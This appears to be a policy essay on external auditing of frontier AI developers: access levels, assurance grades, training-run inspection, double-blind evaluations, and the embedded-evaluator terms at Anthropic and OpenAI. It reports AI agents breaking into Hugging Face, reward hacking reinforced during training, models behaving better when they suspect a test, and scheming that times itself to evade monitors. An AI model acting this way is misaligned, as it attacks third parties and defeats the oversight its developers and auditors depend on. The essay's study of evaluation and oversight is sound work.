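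On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own investigation and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the METR and Redwood work as incomplete and limited in scope. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans publicly responded that day to Hawley and Senator Chris Van Hollen, saying the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what it had learned, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His statement is true, but it doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI set the limits of the independent inquiry.

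Some people in the AI safety field were just as critical. Under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter directed all of their criticism at OpenAI, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates US plane crashes, and thought legislation might have to require this after serious incidents. The commenter seems right about the goal but a bit hard on the investigation, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives.

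OpenAI did make substantial changes. It paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began to require chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that OpenAI also told House Democrats it was building "automated shutdown capabilities". The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The August investigation did not cover that claim, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it. In October METR reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and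 found gaps, and OpenAI widened its coverage.

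## What does a watchdog need to see?

What an examiner needs to see depends on the claim it is checking, so a demand for "full access" does little to specify what it needs. For example, METR's investigators saw enough at OpenAI to explain why agents had attacked Hugging Face, but they couldn't say how training had produced agents willing to do it, because the agreed scope excluded training.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Anyone auditing a whole company also needs access to its documents, staff and decisions, and to the AI it uses internally. A developer can give extensive access of one kind and little of the others. An evaluator who can study every number inside a model, but only for three days, may well learn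 less than one who can only question the model but has two months to do it.

### The model, information about it, and time

With black-box access, an evaluator can question a model and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. The evaluator can learn more if the developer also supplies versions the public never gets, such as a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The developer can also switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. If the finished product won't explain how to make a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse, but testing a helpful-only version usually resolves this.

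Grey-box access also gives the evaluator a partial view of the model's inner workings. The evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can then calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is instead of asking the same question thousands of times. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator picks. An evaluator who tries hard to bring out a dangerous skill through fine-tuning, and fails, has a much better idea of the worst the model could do.

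Full white-box access lets evaluators examine a model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it works, and its gradients, which show how changes to the network would change its output. Evaluators can look in both for signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming, even when its answers look fine.

Deeper access has become more important because models often recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint piece with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions can't run this experiment. Reading the chain of thought can also miss test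 awareness. When Anthropic examined the internals of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, against 0.8% for awareness the model had put into words.

Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This parity rule is a good one for the near term, because the company has already built the tools and would struggle to argue that they are useless. But it also gives companies a small reason not to build such tools.

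Information about the model covers its training data, the tools and instructions it will have when deployed, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Companies can share each in more or less detail. An example of sharing little detail is OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR couldn't check it. An evaluator who could read the full internal reports and transcripts could see whether the company had tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability or had stopped after a few attempts.

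The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had a week. With less than three weeks, evaluators mostly run the tests they already have because they lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, names Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre among the evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

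Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. An evaluator needs much less access to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it isn't. One working cyberattack proves that a model can produce one, however little else the evaluator saw, while a failure to produce one might only reflect weak testing. With that in mind, the levels support roughly these claims:

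| Level | What the evaluator gets | Can support | Can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including helpful-only and part-trained versions; basic information; at least 20 working days | "Standard tests did not bring out this ability" | "The model lacks this ability", or "it has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour" |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, the classifiers' responses, and a detailed account of the company's test methods | "The ability stayed out of reach even when we trained for it" | "The model is not hiding anything from us" |
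| AL3 | Also full white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports; more than 20 working days | "We looked inside for signs of concealment and found none", or "the company reported its own tests accurately" | Anything about the company's other models, or how its staff use this one |

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger is very hard to find from answers alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within developers' reach, and knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also read the European code as requiring at least AL1. If they are right, a week of testing falls short of the minimum. (They acknowledge that the code, which asks for "appropriate" access, is open to other readings.)

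### What the company does with its models

Even a perfect examination of one model can mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways to make one. An auditor may examine the well-behaved flagship product but not an internal research model with wider permissions. A company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Or it may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the public service's safeguards.

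Their AI Assurance Levels therefore grade the audit as a whole, whereas an access level describes only what an evaluator receives.

| Grade | Duration and rough cost | Evidence | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box tests of one system, with safeguards on and off; some documents; the company's written statements | Whether practice matches the documents; other systems; any deliberate concealment |
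| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant member of staff; continuous monitoring of training and computing use | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
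| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent teams; physical tests of chips | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor largely believes what the company says, and can conclude something like "in three weeks we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks". An AAL-2 auditor gathers evidence directly by rerunning a sample of the company's tests, reading the records of release decisions, asking staff in several departments how those decisions really happen, and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. It won't reliably catch a company that is lying, because the auditor still assumes that the sample is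 representative.

At AAL-3, everything is in scope unless somebody agrees otherwise, and funding has to come from outside the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues would use it, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other was trying to cheat. Their plans include destroying sample chips to look for tampering and rewarding employees who report computing power that the company has not accounted for.

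They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's spring exercise had features of both AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered internal use and past incidents at four companies, but METR relied heavily on what those companies chose to share. The costs in the table are loose estimates, but a frontier developer could afford an AAL-2 audit even if they are several times too low.

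### Why the final version isn't enough

Most outside testing happens shortly before release, on the finished model or something close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this can miss scheming. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well enough to never do anything outrageous where its developers can see, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Both might be true of the finished model but not of the same model halfway through training, when it was clumsier or wrote its intentions down more plainly.

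Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection, ordered roughly from least to most revealing. The first and easiest is to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The second is to inspect the training data and the tasks the model practised on. The third is to inspect the records of the training itself. If a checkpoint pretends to share its developer's aims in an evaluator's test, only these records can show whether the model also did so during real training and earned rewards for it, which would be far more worrying.

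Finally, evaluators could review the developer's own decisions. Training often goes wrong, and staff fix problems as they appear. If they see alarming reasoning, they might respond by training the model on nicer-looking examples. Each fix may be sensible, but enough of them may teach the model to write nicer reasoning without changing its goals. An outsider could discover this only from a log of what staff saw and how they responded.

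Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training. Nobody has yet caught a model scheming in this sustained way outside experiments, so nobody knows quite what to look for. Apollo also has a stake in the answer, because it plans to carry out these inspections itself. But the argument for them is plausible, and they seem to demand little enough of developers to be worth trying. They can run alongside training without delaying a release, and a developer could start by sharing data from an old training run, or from the short stretch between two checkpoints that behave differently.

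The argument about internal use has better evidence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a research model OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have taken place. Apollo Research argued in September that testing final versions could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier. OpenAI's review showed that complex cheating became more common in one of the runs used to train the research model, and OpenAI wrote that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced", according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. An evaluator watching that run might have raised the alarm weeks before the attack.

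The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) favours testing a model throughout its life, whenever certain events occur, such as the model overtaking the previous best during training or gaining a new tool after release. This would be a reasonable compromise between one test at the end and constant monitoring, provided someone tells the evaluator when such an event occurs.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer says it monitors a model wherever the model runs inside the company. No test of the model can confirm this, because the claim is about the company's computers and staff.

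An auditor checking a company's claim that a model is monitored wherever it runs would first have to define the terms, because the claim could be true in a narrow sense while most people understand it in a broader one. "This model" could mean one set of weights, or it could also include checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and copies in internal tools. "Monitored" could mean that software reads every action and chain of thought and alerts a person within minutes, or that the company keeps logs nobody opens. "Wherever it runs" should include training, testing and research experiments, as well as the coding assistants that staff use every day.

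Next the auditor needs a complete list of the places where the model runs. The monitoring team can supply one, but it will leave out any place the team has forgotten, and those places matter most. A better source is compute accounting, the systematic records of how the company's chips were used. Every job that loaded the model should have a matching entry in the monitoring system, and a single job without one refutes the claim as stated.

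Confirming the claim is harder. If 1% of jobs ran without monitoring, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. So an auditor who checks 300 random jobs and finds no gaps can be fairly confident that monitoring covers at least 99% of all jobs. At a company that runs a million jobs, 10,000 could still be unmonitored, and the Hugging Face attack took about 700 agents. The auditor also has to draw the sample from the computing records, because a sample from the monitoring system's own logs would always show perfect coverage.

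A watchdog also needs to know whether the monitors work. METR's researcher tested this at Anthropic by trying to get past them. An auditor could also stage harmless misbehaviour in randomly chosen places and time how long an alert takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the job. Interviews would help too, because engineers know which teams have exemptions and who can switch a monitor off. Incident records show what happened after earlier alerts. At OpenAI, the people who dealt with the July outage did not know how much the discovery in May mattered, and inspecting the software would not have revealed that.

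An AAL-1 auditor could report little more than that the company makes this claim and has documents consistent with it. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that monitoring worked in the systems sampled. Confirming the whole claim would require AAL-3 and reliable compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues warn is technically difficult. If the company refuses to provide the records without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Even a confirmed claim needs a date, because an engineer could start an unmonitored job the next day.

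For now, a careful watchdog would do better to endorse a narrow claim about monitoring than a broad one. For example, it could endorse the claim that a named monitor covered every agent on a named group of machines on a given date. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in October without access on the scale of AAL-3, so a watchdog can refute a broad claim with much less access than it would need to confirm one.

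### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can remove the model's safeguards. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Logs of real use may contain customers' private data, and privacy law restricts who can see some of it. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who could be working on safety.

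Giving outsiders access has led to leaks and thefts before. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2025 attackers breached an outside supplier and stole the login tokens for its chatbot, which many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data. An evaluator with a dozen staff and logins at several frontier developers would be an attractive target.

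Both cases come from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study from the London defence think tank RUSI. After workshops that included evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff, they drew up a matrix that rates kinds of access against kinds of risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

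One study uses expert judgement to rate how much each kind of access to a model would help an attacker. It rates permission to read the model's internals as a high risk for theft of the model and for accidental leaks. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden trigger or remove safeguards. Sharing details of the training data carries a high risk of helping a rival copy the model's abilities. Ordinary questioning is among the safest kinds of access, though it still carries a high risk of helping people find ways round the safeguards. Because the ratings are judgements, they can't show how often evaluators actually cause leaks, and most of the study's examples don't involve evaluators.

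The matrix helps by breaking a general worry into separate problems, most of which have familiar remedies. Evaluators can study the weights through an interface while the file stays on the developer's machines, which would have prevented the LLaMA leak. Logins can expire automatically. Sensitive documents can stay in a secure room on the developer's premises, or go only to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Companies already use both when they examine each other's accounts before a merger.

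These remedies work better for some secrets than for others. Apollo Research distinguishes diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from concentrated ones, which fit in a sentence or two. Training data and chains of thought are mostly diffuse, so a developer can let evaluators read them on its own machines and limit how much they copy. A clever training method is concentrated, so once an evaluator understands it, the developer can rely only on a confidentiality agreement.

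Apollo argues that outside evaluators are useful partly because they can build expertise by working with several developers. Charnock and colleagues also see a risk in this, since an evaluator who has learned how one company trains its models may unintentionally carry that knowledge to another. Using a separate team for each client would reduce the risk, but evaluators would lose some of the expertise they gain from working across developers.

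### Keeping the test secret too

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in its next model's training data, by design or by accident, and a good score then means very little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements have to protect both sides. Normally, either the evaluator hands over its questions or the developer hands over its weights, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind, explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

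AVERI and Google DeepMind tried to avoid that choice in a pilot they announced in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked. The test ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checked the fingerprint against the software it had agreed to, then sent in its secrets over an encrypted connection. Google supplied the weights of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the code to run it, AVERI supplied the questions, and nothing could run until both sides approved.

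Each side can black out the sensitive parts of its code. Because neither side wants to approve code it can't read, the software checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so AVERI could in principle approve hidden Google code and still know that its own questions were safe.

The questions came from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or answers and that AVERI never saw the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran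 a second test with private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The method worked, but the partners published no safety score. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. The public therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not whether the model passed. Withholding the results is reasonable for a first trial, but a watchdog should not do so routinely.

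Trask and colleagues report several gaps in the test. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect some of it or hold it to the agreed list. Google's own services also signed and checked the fingerprint, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, although the test was meant to make trust unnecessary. An enclave can't show by itself that the weights inside it are the ones customers use. AVERI also had only black-box access, and the model was small enough to fit on one chip, whereas the largest models need many.

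It was still a big advance on the previous attempt, in 2024, when Anthropic and the British institute tested GPT-2, an outdated model by then, on five rows of public data. Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computing at under 5%, and say the slow part is now getting people to agree contracts and review code. Standard contracts would probably help the next evaluator more than faster hardware.

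Other groups are trying to extend the idea beyond questions and answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs enclaves, describes work with the think tank Pour Demain on letting auditors record and alter a model's activations without taking the weights away. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed with OpenMined how an evaluator could query a private training dataset without reading the sensitive parts. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post, suggests putting an openly available language model in an enclave to repeatedly check a developer's internal practices, which might include checking logs full of customer data without any person reading them. These methods would address many of the developers' objections to showing outsiders their models and data, but they would help much less with interviews and internal decisions, where someone has to hear the confidential information to judge it.

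The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. It considers them most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous abilities, when a company is introducing a new kind of safeguard, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge. The Forum is right that internal teams know their systems best, and few evaluators would want to replace them. Its view of timing is harder to accept, because the developer judges from its own tests when a model is near a threshold. If the company underestimated a model's abilities, outsiders would assess that model last, if at all.

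## On what terms did Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei made the pledge first, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer take in a team of embedded evaluators, gave METR as an example, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models behave during training. Amodei called embedding "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Placing staff from a neutral body inside each company would be one way to provide the verification that Anthropic had called for in June.

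Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Details of the Hugging Face attack had recently come out, and both companies were under pressure to show that outsiders were checking their work.

### The evaluators' five conditions

Within a week, on 18 September, the evaluators responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people from Transluce, METR, AVERI and SecureBio, who have an obvious interest in good terms for evaluators. The letter welcomes the pledges and sets five conditions that embedded evaluation must meet to be credible.

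Evaluators should be independent. No frontier developer should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and they should accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find. A flat fee would meet this condition, although an evaluator who hopes for a second contract has some reason to be lenient. Evaluators should also have full editorial control of their reports.

Companies should give several organisations with different expertise access, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. If two teams study the same training records and only one thinks the model was hiding something, the public learns that the evidence is ambiguous, which a single confident report might not reveal.

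The letter asks that evaluators be open about their methods, findings, access and contracts. It also asks that confidentiality agreements be narrow, and that evaluators be able to speak to a company's board promptly and without management filtering what they say. The company could still redact, but only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The intellectual property exception alone could allow a lot of redaction, since it arguably covers nearly everything interesting inside an AI company.

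Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The letter asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even after a harsh report.

The letter sets a stricter condition on access than the pledges do. Even a new recruit in marketing has employee-level access, whereas the letter asks for the access of highly privileged employees, meaning the senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments for the company, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Evaluators would use the same systems, data, tools and rooms as those staff, and could talk candidly and one-to-one with anyone relevant.

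The signatories wanted somebody to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions, and gave as an example AEF-1, the Forum's own published standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. Evaluators can also use AEF-1 to disclose the conditions they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its final report will do this. If every evaluator did the same, a reader could compare two reports without working through differently worded contracts. The letter lists METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's principles among the early cases of adoption. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators still have to work under the restrictions they document.

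### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its risk assessment team has. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

The most detailed account of the terms is in Japanese, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by 春夏冬 (2026). Anthropic withholds a few defined kinds of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material, and the architecture of its models (how the networks are built). It reasons that evaluators work with several companies and might leak something by accident, that a leak about architecture would be damaging, and that architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. When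 it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

METR's reassuring conclusion about monitors in May depended on models having to write down their reasoning, which METR knew from details of the models' architecture. A change to the architecture could invalidate that conclusion, and embedded evaluators would need Anthropic's approval to learn of the change. Anthropic might readily approve, but a standing rule would be safer. The rule would require Anthropic to tell evaluators about any change that affects how readable the reasoning is, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

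To limit leaks, Anthropic admits only a small METR team under an enforceable contract. METR has to keep the team's work separate from its other employees, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier get only what Anthropic thinks a narrow study requires, and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain categories of information. Those in the top tier have the same publication rights and also get employee-like access. METR is the only organisation in the top tier so far, but Anthropic says it eventually wants several.

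SecureBio's work shows that an evaluator can learn a lot without working on site. For a trial review it published in July, SecureBio received Anthropic's unredacted risk report on chemical and biological weapons and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, but kept the right to veto or redact the review, as 春夏冬 notes.

In the top tier, Anthropic has given up the veto but still has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may remove. METR can announce that Anthropic has removed something and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. If METR objected, readers would know about the dispute but would have to decide whom to believe without seeing what was removed.

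Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and pays for that work itself. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November and gave each a separate job. Together they cover much of what can go wrong in training and internal use, but none has a general remit to investigate.

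Apollo Research has the longest published assignment. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for "subversion", where a model tries to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This work is close to the inspection of training runs that Apollo had been asking for. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of its interventions in training, and researchers who can explain them.

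METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing tasks well, and it can accidentally reward cheating. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it will choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, running for six weeks from early December. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). It can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and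 what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. That could be very useful for safety, but it is closer to consultancy than to inspection. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is decent evidence of independence, but Goodfire isn't doing a watchdog's job here because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

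### The terms side by side

The published accounts leave several terms open, and the table marks these as unclear.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | Six | Apollo: six. Others: unclear |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team; not customers' data, legally privileged material or, normally, architecture | Selected models, training records, tests and monitoring data, which differ by group; no access to staff messages on Slack |
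| Scope | Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and how its safeguards work in practice | Apollo: subversion. METR: one large training run, and probably monitoring. Transluce: internal alignment tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models |
| Duration | "Ongoing" in Amodei's pledge; any end date is unclear | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR and Goodfire: unclear |
| Payment | Unclear; METR took none for a study at Anthropic from August to October | Transluce: none, though OpenAI pays for computing. Others: unclear |
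| Redaction rights | Only defined categories, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Others: unclear |
| Contact with the board | Unclear | Transluce: can go directly to a board committee, which also receives its unredacted findings. Others: unclear |
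| Right to publish | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports, with limits on what staff say. Transluce: yes, but nothing on internal-only models. Goodfire: some findings. METR: unclear |

Judged by the letter's conditions, Anthropic does better on access and, on paper, on publication. OpenAI does better on variety because it let in four organisations at once, while Anthropic has one in its top tier. OpenAI has also been clearer about evaluators' access to the board. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will see everything OpenAI removes from the public version. Evaluators at Anthropic may have a similar arrangement, and Anthropic should say so if they do.

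Neither company has said much about retaliation against evaluators. The evaluators' main protection for now is that ending an arrangement just after a critical report would badly damage the company's reputation. That should be enough of a deterrent in a good year, but it may not be when the company is about to release a model its revenue depends on.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst term in the table. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, it could tell OpenAI's board committee but not the public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding what its unreleased models can do, but a right to redact would protect that interest without banning publication about a whole class of models.

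### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Outside evaluators do not yet have the same access as employees. Transluce, one of the organisations receiving access, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo Research describes its own rules of access as "scoped". Seven weeks earlier, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo evidently decided that four months on narrower terms was better than waiting. That bargain seems right to me, but the terms are not what Altman offered.

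NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive.

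Von Arx says that in interviews, employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an evaluator might request the records of one training run without knowing that the interesting failures happened in another, and an engineer might mention this. Slack messages are useful for the same reason, and they also show what staff said before they knew an outsider would be reading.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. This reply has some merit. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to let outsiders in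 gradually, and a team with a clear question can learn more in six weeks than a team without one. OpenAI was also under no legal obligation to let anyone in.

But these are reasons for a slower start, and Altman didn't mention one in his pledge. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, an agreement between companies and the US government, and didn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September. He welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but insists that it falls short. A follow-up with Transluce is planned for early 2027. If its staff still can't talk to people OpenAI hasn't approved, it will be hard to keep calling the restrictions a first step.

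Gyges, a critic of Anthropic, argued in September, before the detailed terms were public, that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

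METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured organisation. On 20 October it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Friendship could still affect which questions people ask, and a reader of the finished report can't see that. Gyges is clearly right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't choose to remove its examiners.

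### What Anthropic removed

METR conducted its October review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole document or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, according to 春夏冬, and METR changed no conclusions during their discussions. After seeing the confidential version of the risk report, METR said Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested and recommended that the company publish four of the withheld items.

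The next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

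Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the defined categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that it struggled to describe some redactions without revealing what they hid.

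Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because if a way of using AI doubles the speed of research, publishing it would help every competitor, including the careless ones. Karnofsky wanted his imaginary agency to hold back this kind of information. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction, and the people at Anthropic may not always know either.

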